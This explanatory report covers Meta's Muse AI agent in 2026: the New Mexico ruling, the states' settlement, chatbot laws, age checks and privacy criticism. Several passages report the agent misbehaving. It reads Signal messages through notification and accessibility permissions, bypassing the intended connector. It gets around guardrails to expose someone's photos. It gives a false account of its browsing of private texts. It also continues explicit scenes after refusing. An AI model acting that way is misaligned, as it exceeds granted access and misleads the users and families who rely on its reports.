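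Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's conduct was a public nuisance. He compared its platforms to factories, with psychological harm to children as their pollution, and ordered the company to pay $567 million towards remedying that harm. According to Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections*, $420 million of this is for treatment and $90 million is for screening and assessment. The remaining $57 million covers prevention, public awareness and other costs.

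The judge's fund pays for a five-year programme to repair harm, whereas the jury's penalty punishes past violations. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, explains that such orders can address only harm that the evidence shows is continuing, or highly probable risks. Biedscheid accepted many of the state's proposals and rejected many others.

He did order safeguards for AI chatbots, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL NewsRadio. The report also lists monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, restrictions on notifications, tighter control of adults' contact with minors and better review of child sexual abuse reports. The order, which lasts five years, also requires age assurance and protection against sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images of a victim.

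The judge could act only against continuing harm or highly probable risks, so his inclusion of chatbots suggests that he took the evidence about them seriously. But they were one item in an order largely about social media. The division of the $567 million, as Cibola Citizen and NPR describe it, includes no separate sum for harm from chatbots.

The measures may not have any practical effect for a long time. They would protect only children in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and the company said it would appeal, according to PBS (2026). Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", and said he would ask Biedscheid to make Meta pay in the meantime, KANW (2026) reported. He also said the laws his office had used were badly out of date for the modern internet.

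The two sums total $942 million. The New Mexico Department of Justice called the ruling the first in the country to hold a social media company financially and structurally accountable for designing products that endanger children. If higher courts uphold it, other states will have a model for suing over chatbots as well. Section 230 might matter less in such a case, since no other user writes a chatbot's replies.

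New Mexico won a much larger judgment against Meta that autumn, in a separate case. On 21 October 2026, District Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. A jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, which would have come to about $219 billion at $5,000 each (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*), but the judge reduced the total. The case was not about child safety or chatbots, so the $25 billion is not part of Meta's record with minors and AI.

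### The settlement shortly before Muse's launch

Meta also settled with almost every other state on 26 August 2026, 13 days before it launched Muse. The deal ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, that had begun on 18 August. The states had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use, had illegally collected data from children under 13 and had lied about safety.

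Reports differ slightly on the size of Meta's settlement with the states. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, puts it at up to $17 billion over ten years. *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*, by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, reports up to $18 billion for 48 states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* says a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states the day it was announced. The $18 billion figure probably includes states that had sued elsewhere. New Mexico was not part of the settlement because it had already won at trial, and Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

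The settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day and blocks their access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent changes these settings. Meta must also hide like counts from them, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Neither the California Attorney General's office nor Meta includes a rule about chatbots in its list of the terms.

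Some of the settlement's terms could affect chatbots indirectly. A teenager who has reached the two-hour limit on Instagram presumably can't keep talking to Meta AI there, though the limit would not cover the separate Meta AI app. The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. That could include its claims about AI, depending on how the court reads the decree.

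The $18 billion settlement therefore can't be described as a payment over Meta's chatbots. It is relevant to the reaction to Muse more generally, because Meta agreed to one of the largest child safety settlements in history less than two weeks before asking Americans to trust a personal agent.

### Chatbot laws and their reach

California acted before Congress. State senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) in January 2025, before the Journal published its tests, so Meta's troubles could have added to its support but not prompted it. Padilla's press release, which Lennett quotes, said the bill would require safeguards and let families sue. The State Assembly passed it in the same week as the FTC's orders. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

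SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to make clear that the user is talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual acts. A chatbot that promised a 14-year-old lasting love, as Meta's old rules allowed, would not clearly violate these requirements.

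A stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations with them. Judging by tests in 2025, Meta would have had difficulty meeting that standard with Meta AI. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared that such broad restrictions could unintentionally ban minors from using these tools altogether. No company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful answer, so even a safer chatbot might not have met the bill's standard.

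In Congress, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would go further than SB 243 by banning AI companions for minors. It would also require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors.

Lawmakers wrote all three measures with conversation in mind, before Muse existed, but SB 243 may still cover it. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Muse has a name, a face and a long memory, and some older Americans already use it for company. The law exempts software used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Meta could argue that Muse is a productivity tool, but that argument is difficult to make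 when some people also use it for company.

Even if SB 243 covers Muse, its extra protections for minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, so a minor could bypass them by entering a false birth date. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would address this by requiring chatbot companies to check ages with a stronger method than asking for a birth date. Neither measure covers much of what an agent does with a minor's email, money or browser.

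## Does limiting Muse to adults answer the concern about minors?

Meta's best answer to its critics is that the 2025 scandals involved Meta AI and AI characters, which it let teenagers use, while Muse is for adults. Many of the worst results came from test accounts registered to teenagers, so Meta had a birth date on file and should have treated the user as a minor. Muse should have no such accounts. Meta also launched Muse with the kind of age limit that Fairplay and Common Sense Media had demanded for its earlier chatbots.

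The limit also lets Meta offer adults things that would be wrong for a 14-year-old, but Meta needs to check users' ages, as a wine shop does with its customers.

Minors could still come into contact with Muse. An age check at sign-up can stop a teenager from opening an account as an adult, but the teenager might still use a parent's phone, and a child who never uses Muse can appear in the messages, photos and recordings of someone who does.

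### How Muse checks a user's age

*Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) summarised Muse's terms for Taiwanese readers. Meta last updated the terms on 8 September 2026, the day of the launch. Users must be at least 18, or older where local rules require it. The terms also forbid child sexual abuse material, content that sexually exploits minors, and intimate images of people who have not consented.

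Neither that summary nor Meta's launch announcement describes how Meta enforces the age rule. It is unclear whether a new user types in a birth date, ticks a box or carries over an age from Facebook or Instagram, and whether someone who messages Muse through WhatsApp has to answer a separate question about age.

Meta could use some of the age checks it has for its Quest headsets. It may ask Quest users for a birthday, and it may ask those aged 13 or over to confirm that they have the right account by uploading an identity document or using a payment card, which it charges $1 and then refunds. For an adults-only service, the document would be much better evidence of age than the card, because many teenagers have debit cards.

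Meta is less strict in Horizon Worlds, its virtual world. According to ConnectSafely's *Parent and Guardian Guide to Meta Horizon Worlds*, a teenager can sign up with a Facebook or Instagram account, and Meta accepts whatever age they gave for that account.

If Muse works the same way, a false birth date entered years earlier could give a minor access. Suppose a 10-year-old joined Instagram by entering a birth date that made them 13. Their listed age would reach 18 when they were 15, and they could use Muse for the next three years, while still a minor, without entering another false date.

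Muse may have better clues to a user's age than a social network does, because an inbox and a calendar can contain a school timetable, messages from teachers and a reminder about a sixteenth birthday party. There is no sign that Meta uses this material to check ages, and doing so would mean searching the private data it promises to protect.

A planned privacy feature could make such a search harder. *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) describes a "Confidential VM", due later in 2026, that would encrypt a user's whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not easily read its contents. Software inside the machine could still look for signs of a young user and lock the account without sending anything to Meta, but Meta would have to build it that way.

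### Age detection on Meta's other apps

Meta generally starts with the age users report. *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* (Diwanji, 2021) describes an "age screen" that asks for a birthday, turns away anyone under the minimum age and restricts people who keep trying. Diwanji, then Meta's vice president of youth products, also said the company was developing AI to find and remove underage accounts. The main cutoff on Facebook and Instagram was 13.

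To find a 15-year-old among people who claim to be adults, software has to estimate age from clues such as a birthday greeting that mentions the person's age. On 9 November 2026, four days before TechRadar published the warnings about Muse, Holt (2026) reported in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* that Meta would use this technology more on Instagram, Facebook and Threads. It is unclear whether Meta applies it to Muse.

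It is also unclear how often the software gets ages wrong. It can miss minors or mistake adults for minors, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 10 million users, of whom 300,000 are minors. Software that catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 2% of the adults would find 240,000 minors and miss 60,000. It would also flag 194,000 adults, so almost 45% of the people it flagged would be adults.

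An adult whom Instagram mistakes for a teenager gets stricter settings but can still use the app. Muse has no teenage version, so an adult wrongly flagged as a minor could lose access to the agent that handles their email and bookings. This gives Meta a reason to flag people more cautiously on Muse, even though any minor it missed would be using a product with no safeguards for teenagers.

Meta also has a business reason to avoid extra steps at sign-up, because each one loses some customers, most of them adults. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reported that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, that around a quarter of those with accounts used it each day, and that Meta expected AI to bring in billions of dollars. Mark Zuckerberg has dismissed calls for industry-wide safety standards, arguing that companies already have incentives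 to build safe products because they want customers' trust and fear lawsuits. Those incentives are real, and Meta can hardly ignore them after the summer's settlement and New Mexico's verdict, but it also has to weigh them against the customers it would lose at sign-up.

### Sexual conversation as a choice for adults

The age check matters more on Muse than on Meta AI because Muse is allowed to talk about sex. On 12 October 2026, WIRED published a test in which Muse wrote sexually explicit text at reporter Reece Rogers's request. 林 reports that Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told the magazine that adults could choose such conversations and that the company did not block what it regarded as lawful adult behaviour.

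Six days later, WIRED reported complaints from creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, that Meta restricted their social media accounts while letting Muse hold sexual conversations. Another Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied that an adult's private conversation with an AI was different from promoting a service on a social network. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) likewise reported that Meta stood by allowing explicit conversations with an agent it reserves for adults. In November, *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) reported that Muse had also engaged in sexual role-play as real people.

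Meta's position on private text is defensible as a policy for consenting adults, but its effect on minors depends on the age check. The explicit role-play that The Wall Street Journal recorded in 2025 broke Meta's rules, and Meta could respond by making Meta AI stricter for teen accounts. Muse's rules allow explicit text, and no stricter version will protect a 15-year-old whom the age check mistakes for an adult.

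If the teenager told Muse they were 14, it ought to end any sexual scene immediately, because Meta's terms forbid content that sexually exploits minors. Meta's chatbots often failed to do this in 2025. WIRED's test can't show whether Muse does better, since Rogers approached it as an adult. Testers could find out by opening an adult account and stating a younger age partway through a conversation, but no such test seems to have been published.

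Meta could reduce the risk without asking all its users for identity documents by requiring strong proof of age only from people who want sexual conversation. People who use Muse to order groceries wouldn't need to provide it. This wouldn't address the other dangers to a teenager, such as bad advice about self-harm.

Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre, one of the specialists whose responses Hendrix collected, warned in August 2025 that policymakers might rely too heavily on age limits and leave adults with too little protection. He was thinking of lonely people, whom he considered vulnerable at any age. Relying heavily on an age limit is risky for minors too, because those who get past it have only the safeguards that the company thought adults needed.

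### A teenager who passes as an adult

Teenagers are likely to know about Muse. Meta has promoted it heavily to users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Paul reports, and has advertised it on screens in the New York subway. Muse's mascot, Jolly, is smiling and fuzzy. Meta may keep the promotions in its apps away from teen accounts, but teenagers who ride the subway can still see the ads there.

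A teenager who opened a Muse account as an adult would lose the parental supervision that Meta has built for its general chatbot. Muse is only for adults, so it presumably has no supervision tools for parents. If a 16-year-old told Meta AI about wanting to die, Meta might alert a parent, but the same message to Muse probably wouldn't trigger an alert.

Muse also sends unsolicited messages. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team traced some of these messages to built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. The team member said the prompts made Muse invent information, which tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money, security and safety.

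An adult alarmed by a false message about a bank balance can check it easily enough, but an anxious teenager might find a false warning about safety much harder to dismiss. Meta told reporters that its employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, so teenagers may never receive messages like these. Roberts said the company had already dealt with many of the cases employees flagged.

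### A child with an adult's Muse

Some children will use Muse through a parent's account. Even a perfect age check at sign-up would not stop them, because the account holder is an adult.

In August 2026, before Muse's launch, Fortune (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as writing that his personal agent planned recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends, ordered the ingredients and made suggestions as they worked. He added that his eight-year-old was already using the technology to make videos and code her own ideas. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, objected that he was bringing an AI into his family's most intimate moments, and asked what it did that a loving father could not.

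Turkle's objection is about family relationships, and many parents will see no harm in a recipe. The child isn't really the user when a parent is in the kitchen. But if Meta's chief executive presents an agent as something to enjoy with children, other parents may reasonably conclude that they can share an adults-only product with theirs, and some will eventually leave a child alone with it.

A child alone with a parent's Muse would have the parent's permissions. Muse normally asks for consent before it buys something or sends an email, but that consent isn't meaningful if a nine-year-old presses "approve". Its terms make users responsible for what the agent does, according to Paul, so the parent would probably have to deal with any purchase the child approved.

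The child might also learn things the parent never meant to share. Muse remembers what its user has told it and gives information the user didn't ask for. One Meta employee was chatting with it about tides and fishing weather when it sent him two bank balances. He had never discussed banking with Muse, and the figures may have been invented, but if a parent had connected a real account, real balances could appear on a family tablet.

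Meta could ask for a fingerprint or a PIN before purchases and sensitive conversations. Muse Charm already has a fingerprint sensor, which would help if the device checked fingerprints often enough and accepted only the owner's. The sensor would be useless if a parent bought the device as a present and set it up for the child.

### Children who never use Muse

Muse's usefulness depends partly on information about people other than its user. In its launch announcement, Meta said the agent could remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations to a dinner party. A parent planning a child's birthday party might likewise want Muse to remember which guests were allergic to nuts. Muse would then hold health information about children who had no account.

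Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raised this problem for friends, family and other contacts in general. Walsh (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, went further, writing that Muse builds detailed profiles of people's relationships, covering even people who have never installed it, and updates them hourly. Walsh's post is a polemic that draws on an investigation by TIME, so it is weaker evidence than the investigation. If the description is right, a parent's profile would almost inevitably include their children.

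Muse can also reach private messages in ways its users may not expect. A Meta employee complained that it had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Reuters then reproduced this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages using its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with tools intended for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Connector, the tool Meta expects users to link their apps with.

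Signal encrypts messages on their way between two phones, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt them to display them, so a parent's Muse may be able to read what a teenager sends that parent on Signal. The teenager would have no way of knowing. Ma reports that an employee found Muse had notification access on Android by default, whereas Meta says people have to opt in. Either way, the permission comes from the parent, not the teenager.

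Chen wrote on 9 September that Muse had accessed "a child’s private iCloud photos" during Meta's internal testing. Chen named no source, but the claim appears to come from a Reuters report from the day before, in which Paul described internal posts by Meta employees. According to one post, an agent had got around its guardrails and exposed a person's iCloud photos after someone asked it to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party.

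In the Reuters account, the child is having the party, and the photos belong to an unspecified person, probably an adult. Nothing in it suggests that Muse entered a child's account. Chen also described Meta's August settlement as the end of a privacy lawsuit, although the states' case was mainly about harm to young users, so the article is not reliable on the details.

The original incident still raises a privacy problem for children. Pictures of a birthday party usually show several children, most of them from other families, and their parents may not know that an AI agent can search them. Reuters did not report whether the exposed photos were the party pictures, or who saw them. Meta did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on the incident. The company had postponed Muse's release in April to make it more secure, and Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, told Reuters that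 the extra work had brought Muse up to the "minimum bar" for release.

In November Paul reported that Muse had sent employees messages about a childcare request they had not made, and Ma mentions an unexpected question about parental control over access to a child's data. Some employees feared that Muse was mixing up accounts. If it was, it may have revealed one family's arrangements to a stranger, whereas invented messages would have disclosed nothing about a real child. Ma, summarising Paul's article, reports that the messages were confirmed as hallucinations, but Paul wrote that Reuters could not establish whether the sensitive data was real.

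Email services and photo libraries already hold a lot of information about children, and parents have always shared such details with each other. An agent can also connect a message, a calendar entry and a photograph, and then act on the combined information. Muse Charm could add recordings of dinner-table conversations. Raising the minimum age for users, even to 25, would not protect a child in any of these situations.

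### Which failures of 2025 could recur?

Meta can't repeat its mistreatment of accounts it knew belonged to teenagers if the adults-only rule keeps such accounts off Muse. Most of Meta's other failures depended on what the software did in a conversation, and some of those could happen again.

| Failure in 2025 | Could it recur on Muse? | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play with accounts registered to teenagers | Not in that form | Whether teenagers can register as adults, in which case Muse's rules allow explicit text |
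| Sexual role-play after a user gives a young age | Yes | How Muse reacts when the user of an adult account claims to be a minor |
| Written permission for romance with children | Unlikely, since Meta has since told contractors to ban it | Meta's internal guidelines for Muse, which are not public |
| Dangerous replies about suicide and eating disorders | Yes | How well Muse recognises distress, whatever the user's age |
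| Public characters that posed as children | Probably not, since people set up a Muse for their own use | Whether Muse agrees to play a child in private |
| A sexualised image of a real child | Yes | Filters on images, since the age of the user makes no difference |

Meta AI resisted harmful requests much better in the summer of 2026 than in 2025, and the work behind that improvement may also have helped Muse. But Meta has chosen to let Muse give responses that Meta AI must not give teenagers. Only tests of Muse itself could show how it behaves.

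There seems to be no documented case so far of a minor harmed through Muse. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about its unwanted behaviour, and Paul describes no such case in them. This is only mildly reassuring, because Muse had been public for less than three months by early December, the posts came from Meta's adult employees, and a teenager who had registered as an adult would appear as one in the company's records.

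## What did experts say about Muse in November 2026, and what part did Meta's past play?

In a TechRadar feature on 13 November 2026, Chiara Castro reported that AI experts and campaigners for children's online safety had warned that Muse and the forthcoming Muse Charm created severe risks for children and teenagers. The feature presented the danger largely as surveillance. According to its subheading, the product looks like a toy but experts say it "acts like a spy".

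Most critics of Muse in autumn 2026 worried about personal data, whereas critics in 2025 had objected mainly to what Meta's chatbots told minors about sex and suicide. When Muse's critics brought up Meta's past, their clearest examples were its privacy cases and its settlement over social media. Direct references to the chatbots of 2025 are harder to find. The best-documented connection between the two disputes is Montana's attorney general, who joined other states in 2025 in questioning Meta about sexual role-play with minors, and who announced an investigation of Muse ten days after the TechRadar feature.

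### A toy that listens

Castro wrote that Muse combines a cuddly, disarming design with always-on microphones and the ability to record its surroundings. Either would be less worrying alone. Few children want to carry an office voice recorder around, and a plush toy without a microphone can't pass on what a child tells it. A child who likes the look of a listening device may keep it close, talk to it freely and forget that it belongs to a company.

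Meta's own pictures confirm that the Charm looks like a toy. The claim that its microphones are always on is weaker, since the owner has to start the listening, but recording is still a concern. Meta calls the Charm a "Pocketable AI Agent and Notetaker" and puts capturing notes first in its short description of the device. A teenager who started a recording in a classroom would record everyone within range.

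A child could also become attached to Muse, which would be a concern even if Muse recorded nothing. Fairplay's open letter of May 2025 had made attachment one of its main arguments against companion chatbots for minors. For Muse, the argument is based on its design, since there seems to be no published research on how children respond to it.

Meta says Muse is a productivity assistant for people aged 18 and over. Its marketing of the Charm as a notetaker fits that description. So does the title of its 3 December announcement, which called the Charm the first device "Made Just for Your Muse", meaning an accessory for someone who already uses the agent. Meta is describing its intended customers, while the experts were worried about who else would want the product. Both could be right, particularly because the Charm is cute and went on sale three weeks before Christmas.

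### How far the alarm spread

The alarm about children was fairly narrow. Fairplay and Common Sense Media, which led much of the criticism of Meta's chatbots in 2025, seem not to have issued statements of their own about Muse by early December. Neither group appears to have changed its mind about Meta, but they may have considered an agent that Meta reserved for adults less urgent than the chatbots that companies were offering to teenagers.

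Many people liked Muse. It reached the top of the iPhone download chart in the United States within about two weeks of its launch (Pearl, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*). Two days after Mark Zuckerberg unveiled the Charm, *Meta's Muse Charm has everyone captivated with its Tamagotchi style* (Diaz, 2026) described a warm welcome for the device. Its resemblance to a Tamagotchi, which TechRadar later mentioned in a warning, was then part of the appeal.

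Huge numbers of people downloaded Muse, even though it launched less than two weeks after the settlement over harm to young users. This is evidence that Meta's record did not simply turn the public against the app from the start.

Some writers disliked Muse's cuteness, but their concern was for adults. The design journalist Fear (2026), in *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, asked whether Meta was infantilising its users. A day earlier, Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, had compared Muse's mascot, Jolly, to a Labubu, a furry collectible doll with a toothy grin. He accused Meta of trying to "chibi-wash" its image, after the Japanese "chibi" style of drawing characters small and childlike. He thought people were letting a cute mascot distract them from Meta's history of exploiting personal data.

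By the end of September, critics had already said that Muse looked childish and had too much information about people. The November feature combined these complaints and applied them to children. It is unknown whether Castro or the people she interviewed had read the earlier articles, but they could have reached the same concern without the chatbot scandals of 2025.

### Two months of privacy reports

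Recent reporting also supported the concern about surveillance. In September, TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* described an agent that had browsed someone's texts without consent and then given a false account of what it was doing. TechRadar also published the later warnings about children.

Pearl, summarising a Reuters investigation, wrote that Meta had tested sending some tasks to a "human concierge", a contractor who made telephone calls for the user. One contractor reportedly made racist remarks. A user who believed only a machine was handling a request might have told it things they would not tell a stranger, and a child would be even less likely to suspect that a human was involved.

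In October, critics raised concerns about Muse's effect on people who had never signed up for it. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, wrote that the agent posed major privacy risks to anybody even loosely connected to its users. Krištopaitytė reported that 3.9 billion users of Meta's services could feed the agent's memory of friends, family and contacts. That number is an upper limit, since it counts everyone who uses Meta's services, and only a small fraction of them had downloaded Muse. Later that month, Chow reported that privacy experts were worried about the older adults who were adopting Muse.

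These reports were about adults, but they would have given child safety campaigners good reason to object to Muse even if Meta had never released a chatbot before. If an agent can misread its permissions on an adult's phone, there is no reason to expect it to be more careful with a teenager it mistakes for an adult.

### Montana's investigation

On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multistate investigation of Muse. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), he acted on reports about the profiles Muse compiles and about users who may have seen strangers' private information, such as bank balances. The announcement did not name the other states.

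Reuters could not establish whether the reported bank balances were real. The state's case would be much stronger if the figures came from another customer's account.

Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which attorneys general use to obtain documents before deciding whether to sue. The office is investigating whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep Muse safe and secure. Meta had 30 days to respond, as 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* also reported, so its answer was not yet due in early December.

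Most of the demand is about data, including how Meta uses information from Muse users and whether the agent creates a profile or page for "every person in the user's life". But MadRobot reports that it also covers every document about minors' use of Muse and about how well the age verification works. The answers could reveal what outsiders have been unable to find out, including how many minors Meta has found on the service, but they may stay confidential unless the states go to court.

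Knudsen announced Montana's investigation after TechRadar published the warnings, so it can't have influenced them. The TechRadar feature could have influenced the investigation, but Montana had its own reasons to ask about minors.

### Critics who cited Meta's past

The day after Muse's launch, Gear Live (2026) made the most developed argument based on Meta's history. It listed a 2011 FTC settlement over deceptive privacy claims, a $5 billion penalty in 2019, the discovery that year that Meta had stored users' passwords in readable form, a 2023 FTC charge over making money from children's data, and the August 2026 settlement over social media's harm to children.

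It then explained that the list mattered for Muse because each safeguard depends on Meta enforcing its own rules against itself. Meta owns Sentinel, the program that checks the agent's actions, and runs it on its own servers. Meta also writes the log of what the agent did. Users could worry less about Meta's character if an independent organisation ran Sentinel, but as things stand they have to decide whether to trust the company, and its past conduct is some of the best evidence they have.

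Gear Live's argument about credit cards applies equally to the age limit. Meta wrote and enforces the rule that bars minors from Muse, and parents can't inspect the enforcement process, just as customers can't inspect Sentinel.

Techlicious cited much of the same history and said Meta was asking a lot of users given its record of privacy violations. It said the 2023 charge involved the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule, the US regulation on collecting data from children under 13. That charge is an accusation, so it is weaker evidence against Meta than the 2019 penalty. Techlicious acknowledged that none of these cases concerned Muse, but called them "the record Meta wants you to set aside".

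Dellinger made the same connection in stronger language, calling Meta perhaps the most famous and aggressive exploiter of people's personal data. His article is the closest of these to the November warnings because it criticized the mascot, though he was writing about adults being taken in by it.

In TechRadar, Castro wrote that Zuckerberg's latest products were "triggering familiar red flags". "Familiar" implies that similar concerns had come up before, but Castro could have meant Meta's handling of data, its treatment of young users or both. The phrase is also the journalist's own, so it can't show what the experts had in mind.

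Some critics said openly that Meta's past affected how they judged Muse. They most clearly cited the company's long record on privacy, along with a more recent concern, harm to children on social media. The internal rules that permitted romantic chats with children would have been an obvious example for a child safety campaigner to use, but that doesn't prove anyone relied on them.

### The state and the privacy group that were involved twice

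Montana was already among the states behind the May 2025 letter about Meta AI, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids*. The states asked Meta to say by 10 June 2025 whether it had intentionally removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play with minors, whether any of its products could still engage in it, and whether Meta planned to end it. The South Carolina Attorney General, who led the group, addressed the letter to Meta's chief legal officer.

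Knudsen had also sued Meta over Instagram. StateScoop reported that the suit accused the company of deceiving people about how much sexual and drug-related material young users could see, and sought up to $10,000 for each violation. Knudsen said leaked documents showed that Meta knew it was harming minors but kept telling parents the product was safe. An official who believes this will probably want proof that an adults-only rule works, which may be why the demand about Muse asks for documents on age verification. This is an inference from the lawsuit, whereas the reasons MadRobot reports for the new investigation come from that autumn's privacy coverage.

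The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and campaign group, also signed Fairplay's letter against companion chatbots for minors in 2025, and later criticised Muse in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*. But EPIC campaigns on data collection by all kinds of companies and governments, so it would very likely have objected to an agent with access to people's email, messages and bank accounts even if it had never heard of the chatbots.

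Critics who were involved in both disputes knew about Meta's earlier conduct, but their involvement doesn't show how much that knowledge changed their view of Muse. It may have changed a privacy group's view very little.

### Old complaints that sound like new ones

Some of Muse's failures look much like those of 2025, even where nobody drew the comparison. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026), published the day before TechRadar's feature, described a test by Vanniall, an adult performer who pretended to be one of her own fans. She asked Muse to play Vanniall at a convention and to send a new picture with each reply, and Muse agreed. When she added that the character should never say no, Muse refused. It refused again when she suggested basing the character's consent on her professional work, on the grounds that this work did not amount to personal consent.

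But Muse created a fictional double indistinguishable from Vanniall. With light prompting, it then played out explicit scenes in which the double went along with every advance. Vanniall included a situation based on a fan who had grabbed her at an event, to see whether Muse would discourage such behaviour. She found that Muse encouraged it.

The pattern resembles The Wall Street Journal's tests of Meta AI in 2025, when the chatbot often refused a sexual scene but continued after the tester slightly rephrased the request. It also resembles the AI characters that copied celebrities without permission. In both years, the software seems to have identified a limit but failed to keep to it during a longer conversation. But Vanniall's experiment involved only adults, and Meta allows explicit conversation on Muse, so the limit at issue was a real person's consent, not a user's age.

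Vanniall told Cole she had known about the problem with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, and had hoped Muse would have better guardrails. At least one of Muse's critics therefore initially expected more of Meta than of a competitor. The test made her more critical, and a grudge over earlier chatbots doesn't easily explain that change.

Critics of both Meta AI and Muse also raised concerns about memory. In 2025 Common Sense Media criticised Meta AI for returning to a tester's weight in later conversations. In 2026 critics objected that Muse compiled profiles of its users and the people around them. The two products may use similar techniques, but the 2025 complaint was about a vulnerable person hearing harmful suggestions, and the 2026 complaint was about who holds the information.

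The use of contractors also came up both times. Contract workers had read people's conversations with Meta's earlier chatbots, and contractors later made telephone calls for Muse users. These similarities give outsiders reason to test Muse for the older faults, but they aren't evidence that the older scandals caused the newer complaints. Two products from one company can easily share a weakness that different people discover independently.

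### Would another company's device have met the same response?

Campaigners were objecting to talking toys long before Meta had a chatbot. In December 2016, Fortune (2016) reported on My Friend Cayla, a Genesis Toys doll marketed as "a real friend". The doll recorded children's voices and sent them to Nuance Communications, a speech recognition company whose clients included military and intelligence firms. EPIC and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (now Fairplay) said this was illegal surveillance of children. They also alleged that the doll secretly promoted Disney.

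The complaint about Genesis Toys is very similar to the one about Muse Charm ten years later. Both involved a friendly character and hidden data collection by a company with commercial reasons for it. Genesis Toys had none of Meta's history, so that history can't have been necessary for the reaction.

AI has since made such toys far more talkative. From November 2025, Fairplay, the American consumer group PIRG and Common Sense Media warned families about toys that hold open-ended conversations with children. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toy outputs it tested to be inappropriate, though testers choose their prompts, so the rate at home might be higher or lower. Anyone who followed child safety would have known about these warnings by the time Meta put an AI agent in a device that reviewers compared to a Tamagotchi.

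Other large AI companies have met a similar response. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and promised stronger protections. Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to pause marketing it.

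In the assessment, Common Sense Media credited ChatGPT with refusing explicit sexual role-play. But its testers received no parental alerts after openly discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. A year earlier, the group had reached a very similar verdict on Meta AI, saying that nobody under 18 should use it. It evidently holds other companies to harsh standards too.

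Moon (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*, that a coalition of states had also asked OpenAI for documents about its activities. A multistate demand is therefore weak evidence that officials singled out Meta over its past.

None of these cases matches Muse exactly, because Genesis Toys made its doll for children and OpenAI designed its teen mode for teenagers, while Meta says that Muse is only for adults. A better comparison would be a cute, adults-only AI gadget from a company with a clean record, but no such product seems to have attracted similar attention.

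If OpenAI or Google sold a similar device, campaigners would probably raise the same concerns about its toy-like design and microphone. A small company might escape notice, mainly because few teenagers would see its product, whereas Meta can promote Muse inside apps that many of them open every day. A company with a better record might also get more credit for its age limit. Meta has less claim to that credit because its earlier chatbots had sexual conversations with accounts it knew belonged to teenagers.
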